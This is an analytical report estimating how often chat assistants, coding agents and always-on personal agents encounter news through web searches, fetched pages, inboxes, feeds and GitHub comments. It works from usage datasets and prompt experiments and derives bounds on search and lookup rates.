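*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. The researchers recruited users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to request their chat histories and donate them. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including these histories. The files record which responses involved a web search.

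*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the method and most of the ChatGPT data. The method's main advantage is that people had most of these conversations for their own purposes, before they had any reason to expect a researcher to read them.

| Platform | Donors | Turns | Turns with a search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 690,754 | 42,273 | 6.1% |
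| Grok | 100 | 53,840 | 3,004 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 36,020 | 1,730 | 4.8% |
| Claude | 102 | 64,354 | 1,696 | 2.6% |

These shares understate how often assistants have searched recently, because they pool the donors' whole histories and search rates rose over that time. The ChatGPT data begins in December 2022, before ChatGPT made any tool calls. If its search rate had risen linearly from zero, with the same number of turns every month, the latest rate would be twice the average, or about 12%. The Grok data shows no searches before early 2026, so the earlier turns lower its average. DeepSeek's rate also rose sharply in early 2026. The order of the platforms may therefore reflect when the donors were active as much as how readily each assistant searches.

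The donors weren't typical users either. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. About half lived in the United States, 30% paid for a subscription, and 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. That preference may have raised the search rate, but heavy users also turn to ChatGPT for companionship and advice, which may not require a search. Donors on the other three platforms averaged only about 91 conversations each, so the minimum of 100 can't have applied to all of them.

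The number of turns is also somewhat uncertain. Karnam and colleagues counted 825,672 from 300 ChatGPT users, while Amani and colleagues counted 690,754 from those users and ten more. They probably used different counting rules. With the larger number, ChatGPT's share would be about 5% instead of 6%.

For exposure to news, the share of conversations that include a search matters more than the share of turns, because what an assistant finds in one turn can stay in the context for the next. The donated ChatGPT conversations average 4.8 turns. At most 29% of them included a search (42,273 of 143,730), and the share is lower if some included several. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, though a few very long ones raise that average a lot. A headline that ChatGPT found in the morning could still be in the context when the user came back in the evening.

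### Topics and types of model

Amani and colleagues found that assistants searched most often on topics that need current or local information, such as travel, weather, shopping and events, and least often on programming, mathematics and language. ChatGPT searched much more often for travel questions than for health questions, and health was the most common topic among Karnam and colleagues' donors.

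On Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, the search rate for some topics briefly approached 100%. Those peaks may not mean much, because splitting about a hundred people's conversations by topic and month leaves few turns in each group.

Only some of these searches are likely to return news. Someone who asks about events in a city may be looking for a concert, but the results could include a report that an earthquake has closed the venue. A request to correct someone's grammar would rarely lead to a search, even on a day with major news.

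On ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) searched more often than other models. Choosing one for a hard question may therefore also make a search more likely.

By early 2026, nearly all the donated ChatGPT turns that used a tool included a web search. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool. If search was still the main tool, ChatGPT was searching on up to about a fifth of turns. The true rate could be much lower, since OpenAI kept adding other tools and may count tool use differently.

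### The same thousand prompts on four models

People bring different questions to different products, so donated conversations can't show which assistant searches most readily. Amani and colleagues therefore sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API. They used the first messages of donated ChatGPT conversations, leaving out any that contained personal information.

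| Model | Prompts with a search | Possible rate on ordinary first messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2–14% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 22–58% |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 56–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 67–83% |

The researchers chose 500 of the prompts because they had triggered a search in ChatGPT and the other 500 because they had not. Only 6.1% of all donated ChatGPT turns included a search, so the counts are not rates for ordinary use.

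The counts do, however, put limits on the ordinary rate, shown in the last column. Claude searched on 825 prompts. Even if those included all 500 that had triggered a search before, Claude must also have searched on at least 325 of the other 500, or 65%. Weighting the two groups as they occur in the donated data gives a lower limit of

0.061 × 100% + 0.939 × 65% ≈ 67%.

The upper limit is 82.5%, which assumes that Claude was no less likely to search on prompts that had triggered a search before. The other ranges are calculated the same way. The ranges are all rough, partly because first messages may trigger searches more or less often than later ones. Removing personal information probably also removed many messages that need no search, such as requests to rewrite a private letter, which would make all the rates too high.

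The order of the companies in the test is almost the reverse of their order in the donated data, with Claude searching most in the test and least in the donated conversations. The donated Claude conversations came from different users, stretched back over time and ran under the instructions of Anthropic's app, any of which could have lowered the rate. For a company that builds its own agent on an API, the test is probably the better guide. On questions like these, an agent with an optional search tool would search about six times as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with GPT-5.3-chat.

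GPT-5.3-chat must have skipped the search on at least 360 of the prompts that had once triggered one in ChatGPT. Older OpenAI models had handled many of those prompts, and some users may have turned search on manually. Whatever the reason, a past search in ChatGPT is a poor predictor of whether a newer OpenAI model would search for the same question.

Searching did not always make the answers more accurate. For prompts where a model had chosen to search, another AI model scored the accuracy of its answers with and without search on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.3-chat's average rose from 2.81 without search to 3.50 with it, while Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. The AI judge is not very reliable, since its accuracy scores came within one point of the typical human score on only two-thirds of 30 checked answers. But if many of Claude's searches don't improve its answers, Anthropic has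 a reason to make later models search less, which would also reduce their exposure to news.

### Changing the instructions

How readily a model searches could depend on its training or on the instructions in its harness. To separate the two, Amani and colleagues took the search instructions for three OpenAI models from a public GitHub collection of system prompts (a product's standing instructions) that people had extracted from the products.

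The instructions for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, encourage searching most strongly. They include "Err on the side of over-browsing" and direct the model to search for general topics that might be in the news, such as "Apple". A question about Apple's early history could therefore lead o4-mini to read that morning's headlines about the company. The instructions for GPT-5.3-chat are longer and also call for a search in many situations, including questions about public figures, purchases, and medical or legal matters. But they rule out searching during small talk, or to translate or summarise text the user supplied. GPT-4.1-mini has a shorter list of situations, including any in which it would otherwise decline to answer because its knowledge might be out of date.

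The researchers gave each model each set of instructions and ran the 1,000 prompts again.

| Instructions written for | Prompts GPT-5.3-chat searched on | Prompts GPT-4.1-mini searched on | Prompts o4-mini searched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini | 169 | 440 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, a fall of about a quarter. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 prompts instead of 140, a rise of about a fifth. In relative terms, the instructions had a similar effect on both models. The choice of model mattered far more, since o4-mini searched between 3.4 and 4.4 times as often as GPT-5.3-chat under identical instructions.

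Two products built on the same model could therefore have somewhat different exposure to news because of their instructions. A firm that swaps one model for another may change its agents' exposure severalfold, even if it keeps the same instructions. The differences of a few prompts, such as 634 against 640, could easily be chance.

The test probably understates how much a harness can control searching, because all three sets of instructions encourage searching for current information. An instruction never to search would presumably have had a larger effect, and a harness can also remove the search tool or force a search before every reply. The counts also don't describe ChatGPT today. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026, though developers could still use them through the API.

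### Semrush's higher figures

Semrush's *ChatGPT traffic analysis* gives much higher rates. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* quotes it as saying that the share of "search-enabled sessions" ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026. Semrush sells marketing software to customers who want to know when ChatGPT sends people to their websites. Its analysis used clickstream data, which records the pages people visit. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, published on a trade site that Semrush owns, describes more than a billion lines of American data from that period, drawn from a panel of 200 million users.

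Part of the gap comes from the difference between sessions and turns. A session here is one visit to ChatGPT, which may include several turns. It counts as including a search if ChatGPT searches at least once. If a user sends five messages in one session and ChatGPT searches for one of them, the search rate is 100% by session but 20% by turn.

This can't explain the whole gap, because Semrush's sessions are short. The average was about 1.2 queries per session for most of 2025 and 1.75 in February 2026. For that month Semrush puts the search rate at 34.5%, which both articles describe as a share of queries. If the figure is really a share of sessions, like the range that MediaPost quotes, the share of queries with a search was at least

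34.5% / 1.75 ≈ 20%.

Even this is more than three times the 6.1% in the donated ChatGPT data, though much of the difference is probably due to the years of older conversations in that data. "Search-enabled" may also include visits where the user had search on but ChatGPT didn't use it. Still, 20% is close to the maximum implied by ChatGPT's tool use in June, so a search rate of around one turn in five is plausible for the first half of 2026. At that rate, a conversation of average length would include about one search.

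GPT-5.3-chat's results suggest a lower rate, since it would have searched on at most 14% of ordinary first messages. ChatGPT also offered reasoning models at the time, which may have raised the product's overall average.

The two sources also show different trends. Searching rose steadily in the donated conversations, but Semrush's rate fell from 46% in late 2024 to 34.5% in February 2026, with a decline every month from November 2025. OpenAI officially launched search in ChatGPT on 31 October 2024, according to an earlier Semrush announcement, so some of the early searches may have come from people trying the new feature. A change in who uses ChatGPT could also explain the difference. The donors were established users, while "hello" and "hola" were among the five most common prompts in Semrush's panel. If many casual users joined, the overall rate could fall even while established users'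 conversations included more searches.

MediaPost suggests that OpenAI's frequent model updates may have changed how readily ChatGPT searched. Neither article links a specific rise or fall to a specific update, and a change to ChatGPT's website could have affected what the panel detected. If the swings are real, an exposure estimate based on one month could be off by a factor of four in another.

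### How an update changes exposure for everyone

Users of a chat assistant mostly get the default model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users in August 2026, and that OpenAI began moving them to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October. Subscribers to the more expensive plans had started moving to GPT-6 Sol the day before. Neither the donated conversations nor Semrush's data cover GPT-6, so ChatGPT's current search rate could be well above or below a fifth. OpenAI's models searched at very different rates on the same prompts, so a new default could greatly raise or lower the number of searches within days, and with it the number of conversations in which the assistant comes across the news.

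On 14 September, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a reasoning model for harder questions. This may have reduced searching among subscribers who don't choose a model themselves, because reasoning models searched more often in the donated conversations.

Some changes are accidental. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer, because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI does not report whether this affected searching, but if models search more when they think for longer, the mistake could have reduced exposure to news for weeks.

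Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* suggests how quickly an update can take effect. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began showing more prominent links to brands in its answers. Visits from ChatGPT to the websites Similarweb tracks rose 157.7% from one week to the next, and daily traffic jumped immediately and stayed high. Similarweb, which sells traffic data, measured clicks by people rather than searches by the model, so this is only an analogy for changes in how often an assistant searches.

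A company can also put news directly into its assistant's context. Willison notes that Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, because the model's answers might otherwise contradict this. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude 4.7, whose training data was recent enough to make it unnecessary. If a company added a similar line about a war or a coup, every new conversation under those instructions would contain the news, even if the assistant didn't search the web.

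## How often do coding agents look at the web?

Coding agents rarely look at the web. Searches and page fetches make up about 1% or less of their tool calls, and most of the pages they open are about software. A session can include a hundred calls, so the share of sessions that use the web is higher, perhaps around a tenth. Agents can also read news without going online, in the bug reports and comments that people write for them.

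### One tool call in a hundred

SyFI TraceLab is a public collection of Claude Code and Codex records from the University of Washington. It covers 52 users, 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls between September 2025 and July 2026. Of those calls, 73.4% ran commands, 10.4% wrote or edited files, and 9.3% read or searched them. Web and remote lookups made up 1.0%, or about 7,400 calls.

The users are far from typical. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe the first release as a record of their own daily work with the two agents, which was building and testing computer systems for research. People who maintain a shop's website might look things up more or less often.

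Two other collections also have low rates. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of programming sessions that volunteers logged publicly, 6,979 of almost 2 million tool calls (0.3%) used a web tool. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose work the user threw away are often missing, because the logs become public only when the user saves code to the project.

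*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample that didn't depend on volunteers. It covers 3.2 million US users of GitHub Copilot's agent in two Microsoft programming tools, Visual Studio and VS Code, during the first week of June 2026. They made 774.7 million tool calls over 13.5 million sessions. No web tool is among the 15 most used, so each accounts for at most 0.7% of calls, the share of the fifteenth tool.

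### Fetching pages with shell commands

TraceLab's 1.0% leaves out pages that agents fetch by running a command. For example, an agent can read a web page by downloading it with the program curl, but TraceLab counts that call as a command rather than as use of a web tool.

SyFI TraceLab also lists the programs that agents ran in 423,280 of these command calls. Most of the programs search text files, cut them into pieces or print progress messages. Going by SyFI TraceLab's counts for each tool, the list leaves out about 76,000 calls that continued an earlier command and 47,000 calls to a Codex tool called exec.

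Neither curl nor wget, a similar program, is among the 15 that TraceLab names. If those 15 are the most common, there is a limit to how often agents can have run curl. Seven of them account for 55.1% of all program runs. The other eight must each be at least as common as curl, and all nine have to fit into the remaining 44.9%, so curl's share can be at most

44.9% / 9 ≈ 5%.

That limit is loose, because agents ran programs about 1.3 million times, and 5% of that would be 65,000 runs of curl, nearly nine times the number of recorded lookups.

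*SWE-chat* directly counted network commands such as curl and wget, which made up 1.6% of its tool calls, about four and a half times as many as the web tools. Together, the two categories come to 1.9%. Some of the network commands had nothing to do with web pages, because the category includes ssh, which logs in to another computer, and programmers often use curl to test a server they are building.

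The count could also be too low. *SWE-chat* puts each call in a single category, so a command that changes folder and then runs curl may count as a file operation. Claude Code often combines programs this way, averaging 5.6 per command in TraceLab. An agent can also fetch a page from inside a Python script or through an MCP server that operates a browser.

Copilot's agent has fewer opportunities to fetch pages with terminal commands. In Liu and colleagues' data, 17.0% of its calls ran terminal commands, while all command calls together made up 73.4% of calls in TraceLab. Codex's default sandbox blocks commands that access the network unless someone approves them.

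### From calls to sessions

As with chats, the share of sessions that include a lookup matters more than the share of calls that are lookups, because a single lookup can be enough to expose an agent to news.

SyFI TraceLab gives an average of 92.3 tool calls per session. Multiplying by 1.0% gives 0.92 lookups per session, which might suggest that nearly every session uses the web. But a few very long sessions raise the average. If each call had an independent 1% chance of being a lookup, the chance of at least one in a session of n calls would be

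1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Session length | Tool calls | Chance of at least one lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 8 | 8% |
| Median | 23 | 21% |
| 90th percentile | 148 | 77% |
| 99th percentile | 1,262 | Almost 100% |

Averaged over all sessions, this comes to roughly a third. Even that is probably too high, because lookups tend to cluster in the same sessions. An agent that searches usually opens a result or two and may search again, while an agent renaming variables has no reason to look anything up.

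A developer's own logs show how much this clustering can matter. The sample output in yurukusa's *cc-web*, a small tool for counting web use in Claude Code, covers 755 sessions and 2,460 web calls, or 3.3 per session. Only 96 sessions (12.7%) included a web call, compared with about 96% if the calls had been spread randomly across sessions. One session accounted for 794 calls, almost a third of the total.

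The output is undated and seems to describe one person's work, so 12.7% is a poor guide to what other people's agents do. It may also be too low for this developer. Two related tools that also read subagents' logs counted 3,929 searches and fetches, though the developer may have run them at a different time. If subagents made many of the extra calls, some sessions that appear to be offline may have used the web through a subagent.

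If TraceLab's lookups were as clustered as this developer's, with an average of 25.6 in each session that had any, they would fit into about 290 sessions, or 4% of the total. The true share of sessions with a lookup is therefore probably between 4% and a third, not counting pages fetched by command. In *SWE-chat*, at most 39% of the almost 18,000 sessions used the web tools, and that assumes no session used them twice. With this developer's clustering, the share would be under 2%. Neither project reports the share, but someone could count it from the data both have released.

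These ranges overlap with the rate for chat assistants. At most 29% of the donated ChatGPT conversations included a search, so a coding session may be almost as likely as a chat to use the web, even though web calls are a tiny share of all the calls coding agents make. Coding agents and chat assistants differ more in what they look for.

### What coding agents look up

Coding agents mostly look for documentation, code, packages (ready-made pieces of software) and explanations of errors. *cc-fetch*, by yurukusa, lists 1,522 page fetches from 363 sites. The most fetched sites were GitHub, with 13.7% of fetches, and itch.io, a site for independent games, with 10.3%. The rest of the top eight are documentation sites, blogging platforms and a library of game artwork.

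No news outlet is in the top eight, so none can have received more than 38 fetches (2.5%). Some news outlets could be in the "Other" category, which contains over a third of the fetches. Posts on the blogging platforms could also cover news, but an agent looking for programming advice would probably open a post about programming.

The developer's searches have a similar mix. Of the 2,407 that yurukusa sorted by keyword in *cc-search*, 40.0% were about making games and 21.7% about Claude or AI. The categories don't include news, so any searches for it would be among the 26.7% that matched no topic. A programmer at a bank would search for different things, but probably wouldn't need news much more.

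The way coding agents fetch pages also limits what they come across. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a search in Claude Code returned only the title and address of each result, and the agent had to fetch a page separately to read it. The titles are for pages that match a question about software, so they are unlikely to report breaking news, though a title alone can be enough to report an event. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested how agents request documentation pages and found that Claude Code and Copilot each sent one request per prompt, while the most active agent, Cline, sent four. Agents that fetch so few pages have little chance of reaching a news site.

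The pages coding agents open seldom mention current events. Pkg Stats, a site that lists JavaScript packages, surrounds each package's description with search tips, a sponsor's message and a note from the person who built the site. Software manuals are similar, and many change only when the software does. There will be exceptions, because a package's author can write anything in its description. A programmer whose city is under attack might explain there why updates have stopped, and an agent that opened the page to check a version number would learn of the war.

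Agents often don't need the web, because the answer is in the project. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 *SWE-chat* sessions, including 2,034 occasions when a test, build or tool call failed. The agent responded first by reading code in 31.0% of these cases, by trying the same thing again in 19.9%, and by reading documentation in only 5.4%. The study covers only files in the project, so it can't show how often agents searched the web for an error message.

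Gao and Chen also found that 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved files meant for agents, either standing instructions or the agents' own working notes. Like Codex's memory feature, the notes could carry news from one session to the next.

### When the news is about software

News of a serious security flaw in a popular package would reach coding agents much faster than news of an election. Developers would ask their agents whether a project was affected and tell them to install the fix. Some package managers print a warning when they install a version with a known flaw, so an agent could learn of the flaw during an unrelated task. The official description of the flaw would soon be on the sites that agents already use for documentation.

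Some coding agent sessions start without anyone typing a request. In *AgentLogs*, the dataset of agent runs on GitHub, alerts about security, code quality or test coverage started about 1,900 sessions, or 0.3%. That share is from more than a year of ordinary conditions, and it could rise sharply in the days after a major flaw becomes public.

News about AI may also reach coding agents early. More than a fifth of yurukusa's searches were about Claude or AI, probably because the developer builds tools for Claude Code. An agent that searches for help with Claude could easily come across an announcement about a new model or an incident involving an old one, though it might work for months without opening a page about a war.

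### Issues and comments

People can also bring news to an agent that has no web access. On GitHub, they report bugs and request changes in posts called issues, and discuss proposed changes to the code in pull requests. *AgentLogs* covers 635,886 sessions, nearly all run by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and records what started almost all of the sessions.

| What started the session | Share of sessions |
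|---|---|
| A mention of the agent in a pull-request comment | 29.5% |
| A prompt typed on the website, a phone, an editor or the command line | 19.2% |
| An assigned issue | 18.0% |
| A mention of the agent in a pull-request review | 12.8% |
| GitHub's API, Copilot chat or a connected service such as Slack | 10.8% |
| A request for a Copilot code review | 5.6% |
| A failed automated run | 1.9% |
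| A request to fix problems found in a review | 1.6% |
| A security, quality or coverage alert | 0.3% |

Nearly all the code-review requests fall within two weeks in late 2025, when GitHub seems to have recorded them as agent sessions. Without them, the other shares would be slightly higher.

Comments, issues and reviews together started about three-fifths of the sessions. People write most of this text, and it can mention anything relevant to the work. A developer might ask the agent to turn off deliveries to a port because fighting has closed it, or to move a service to another data centre after a flood.

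The agent may read more than the request that started the session. In *AgentLogs*, 3.8% of tool calls, or between one and two per session, were GitHub operations such as reading issues and posting comments. An agent that opens an old issue to understand a bug also reads any comments people have added since.

Comments are a better source of news than issues because a comment that tells the agent to do more work is usually recent, while an assigned issue may have been written months ago. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,581 pull requests that began with an assigned issue. In 42% of them, at least one later comment set the agent to work again, and half of those pull requests had two or more such rounds. An agent whose first session ended before an event could therefore learn of it when someone commented the next day.

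Most comments probably contain no news. In the 20 pull requests that Sohail and colleagues read closely, developers mainly suggested other ways to write the code, refined what they wanted, or pointed out bugs and misunderstandings. The full sample covers only fairly popular public projects between August and November 2025 and leaves out work that began with a typed prompt.

*AgentLogs* covers a longer period and more projects, but only public ones with at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Just 2.18% of the projects it checked had used the agent. Activity on the platform has fallen from about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 to about 840 in September.

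Private company projects may well expose agents to more news than these public ones. Issues in company projects are more likely to concern customers, suppliers and offices, all of which a war or a storm can disrupt, whereas a public project is often a tool for other programmers. *AgentLogs* can't show how large the difference is, but it includes the text of prompts and tool results. Researchers could search that text for mentions of past events and measure how often news reached agents in public projects, and how soon after the event.

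## What do browser agents and personal assistants come across?

Browser agents and personal assistants read inboxes, social media feeds and shopping sites, where news turns up far more often than in software manuals. Users seldom ask them for news. In a 2025 study of Perplexity's browser agent, news made up 0.59% of tasks, but more than a third of tasks took place on email, messaging, video or social media sites. Newer assistants also run on a schedule or start when a message arrives, so one assistant can have dozens of chances a day to come across news.

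### What people asked Comet to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) examined Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, type and fill in forms. The study covers millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers drew a random sample of 100,000 agent users and used a classifier to sort all of their agent queries by topic. They counted a query only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, which excluded questions that needed only a web search.

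News made up 0.59% of these queries, social media and messaging 6.69%, investments and banking 2.25%, and sports 0.42%. Coursework was the largest category, at 12.86%. Requests for help with online games were five times as common as requests for news.

The news share is small enough for classification errors to matter. The classifier's category labels matched human labels on 83% of a sample of 1,000 queries. At a news share of 0.59%, that sample would include about six news queries, too few to show how well the classifier recognises them. If it wrongly labelled one in 200 of the other queries as news, the true share would be only about 0.1%. If it missed half of the news queries and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 1.2%.

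Comet's early users were not typical either. In a later survey, the usual respondent was a man aged 35 or over with a full-time job in technology. People who had access before the general release on 2 October were a third of users but made two-thirds of agent queries, partly because they had longer to use Comet. The study also excludes enterprise accounts, so it may miss a lot of office work.

The researchers work at or with Perplexity, and the paper lists contact addresses there and at Harvard Business School. Outsiders can't check the private records it relies on. Perplexity wants people to think its agent does valuable work, but it has little reason to distort the news figure in particular. The age of the data is probably a bigger problem. The study's agent worked on one website at a time, and in late October 2025 Perplexity began replacing it with one that handles several tabs and so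 may read more pages per task.

### News on the way to something else

The 0.59% figure measures sought exposure, where the user wants news. Incidental exposure depends more on where the agent goes for other tasks.

| Site | Share of agent queries | Where news could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | 11.97% | Shared documents and comments |
| Email services | 11.23% | Subject lines, newsletters, personal messages |
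| LinkedIn | 9.42% | The feed of posts on the home page |
| YouTube | 7.03% | Titles of recommended videos |
| X | 2.00% | Posts and trending topics |

In one of the paper's example queries, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe them from promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. To do that, the agent has to look through a list of senders and probably their subject lines. A newspaper's breaking-news alerts arrive often and look similar to promotions, so the agent could read about an earthquake while deciding whether to cancel them. Nearly a third of the queries about managing email involved deleting or unsubscribing, and about half involved searching or filtering.

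Other sites show news beside the content the agent needs. An agent that opens YouTube to summarise a lecture may also load a column of recommended videos, some with news headlines as titles. LinkedIn's home page shows posts from the user's contacts, who may be discussing an event that affects their industry. An airline might put a banner about closed airspace above its search form. Flights and other transport made up 2.73% of queries, so an agent could learn of a volcanic eruption while booking travel even if nobody asked about it, though it probably wouldn't learn of a resignation in a foreign government that way.

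Comet users sent the agent to the *New York Times* website nearly nine times as often for games (0.44% of all queries) as for news (0.05%). An agent would come across the day's headlines if it reached a word puzzle through the home page, but might not if it opened the puzzle directly.

Email services, LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram, messaging services, X and Facebook together account for 36.5% of queries. Suppose every news query turned up a particular event. Incidental exposure on those sites would match it if the event also turned up in

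0.59 / 36.5 ≈ 1.6%

of the tasks there. On the day a war began, a much larger share of inboxes and feeds would probably mention it. A minor story might not come close.

### Why 0.59% is a floor

Setting aside classification errors, Comet's agent encounters news of some kind in at least 0.59% of its tasks. This figure excludes all incidental exposure. It also excludes news-seeking tasks that were labeled as something else, because the classifier gave each query only one category. For example, a request to find out why a share price fell would be labeled as investments, even if the answer was in a news report. The figure is also an average over fifteen weeks, so it doesn't show any increase on days of major news.

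For any one event, though, even 0.59% could be too high, because a user who asks for football news may get nothing about a coup. YouTube was the most common site for news queries (21.0%), followed by Google Trends (13.6%), which shows what people are searching for. An agent would learn nothing about this morning's events from a video the user chose last week.

The site shares can't be used as exposure rates. LinkedIn's 9.42% includes job applications, and an application form has no feed. The harness may also remove a sidebar before the model reads the page. Google Docs has the largest share but may be among the sites least likely to carry news, since it mostly contains what the user and a few colleagues have written.

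Email services account for 11.23% of the study's queries overall but only 4.3% to 8.8% in each occupational group, which is hard to reconcile. The figures for Google Docs show the same pattern, so the overall and occupational figures probably count queries differently. Using the lower email figures would weaken the case for incidental exposure but not overturn it, because the case also rests on feeds and video sites.

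### Agents that run without a prompt

The Comet agent in the study started work when its user asked, but always-on agents can start without a request. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that paying users can set a task to repeat as often as once an hour, and free users once a day. ChatGPT can also watch for a change and notify the user, or start work when a new email arrives in Gmail or someone posts in a Slack channel. These event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day per user.

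Some users deliberately expose their agents to news by scheduling a briefing. OpenAI suggests a task that summarises the top three headlines about the user's industry every weekday at nine. A looser request can bring in a wider range of news. In TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature*, the reviewer asked for a morning summary of local events and critical information, and ChatGPT's reply included the previous day's election news. But scheduled briefings don't always contain fresh news. *Using AI to create a personalised daily briefing*, by dantaylorwatt, reports that Google's Gemini answered a similar request with eight stories, none from the past 24 hours.

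Agents that monitor inboxes come across news incidentally. In a walkthrough in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*, ChatGPT reads the day's calendar, finds related messages in Gmail and writes a brief for each meeting. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* lists daily inbox sorting as a use for the company's assistant. If an agent starts whenever an email arrives, a newspaper's alert can trigger the run that reads it. Users can prevent this by limiting the trigger to certain senders or subjects.

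Agents that watch markets may learn of an event in two steps. They first see a sudden fall in prices, which doesn't count as exposure because prices alone don't show what happened. An agent that has to explain the fall would then probably look for news. Three-quarters of Comet's investment and banking queries were requests to summarise or analyse investment information, and 7.8% involved buying or selling shares. An agent that trades shares could do more damage if it reacted badly.

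Other agents run through a list of tasks at fixed intervals. OpenClaw, which is free software, is a popular base for them. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes it as connecting an agent to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The agent keeps its background tasks in one file and its long-term knowledge in another. Both files persist between sessions, so a headline saved there during a background task would still be available in later sessions.

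*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenClaw agents woke about every 20 minutes for a week. They began each session by checking Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could see whatever other agents had posted about the news. Each agent ran about 400 of the 504 sessions that this schedule allows.

Agents can do less than their schedules suggest, particularly on early versions of the software. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another experiment with OpenClaw, scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. An upgrade in February 2026 fixed some of the faults, but the agents still rarely used the scheduling tools to pursue a goal unless a person told them to; instead, they asked for instructions.

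### One inbox monitor and sixty coding agents

An always-on agent may have a much higher exposure rate than a coding agent, because it runs more often and reads other people's messages every time. Suppose an inbox monitor runs once an hour, and on a day of major news 5% of its runs turn up the event. Its expected number of exposures that day is

24 × 5% = 1.2.

Suppose a coding agent runs ten sessions a day, a tenth of them use the web, and 2% of those turn up the event. Its expected number is

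10 × 10% × 2% = 0.02.

The monitor would then have as many exposures as 60 coding agents. The 5% and 2% are invented, but even if both were 2%, the monitor would still match 24 coding agents.

Many inbox monitors could still miss the event, even if the average monitor reads about it 1.2 times. The runs are not independent, since the same newspaper alert may sit near the top of an inbox for hours. The average would also be 1.2 if a fifth of the monitors each read about the event six times and the rest never did. If someone gets no newsletters and few personal emails, their monitor may read nothing about a war all day, however often it runs.

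### Dots and Muse

The two best-known personal agents of late 2026 both do some work unprompted. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September as always-on agents within ChatGPT, each with its own cloud computer. Users set the goals and connect the apps. When a dot has no assigned task, it does what Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) calls "proactive research" through those apps. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* lists a morning report based on the user's calendar as one use. In late October, OpenAI began letting dots text unrequested updates to some American subscribers.

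OpenAI had already moved in this direction with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes it as personalised research and timely updates that appear regularly.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, a dot's proactive research is read-only, and any later action has to pass the usual permission checks. This limits the harm an agent could do after learning of an event, but a dot with read-only access to a mailbox can still learn of the event from any headline in it.

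Dots were at first too expensive for most people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Europe for the first time. Neither that report nor OpenAI's launch notes give the number of users. Forlini adds that OpenAI now sends a dot's tasks to different models to save computing power. If one model reads about an event and another acts for the user an hour later, the second may not know about the event unless it is in the dot's memory.

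Meta released Muse on 8 September in the United States and Canada, with a free version. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse remembers what matters to its user, makes suggestions unprompted, and keeps working after the user closes the app, coming back when something changes or when it needs approval. Muse can read users' email if they allow it. It can also watch prices and use posts they have saved on Instagram, for example to turn a recipe video into a shopping list. It asks before it sends an email or buys anything, but as with Dots, this doesn't limit what it can read.

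Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people set up Muse accounts in the agent's first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* cites the data firm Sensor Tower's similar estimate of 10.9 million downloads. Liu and colleagues counted 3.2 million American users of GitHub Copilot's agent in a single week of June. Setting up an account is a much weaker sign of use than being active in a given week, so the gap between the two products may be smaller than it looks.

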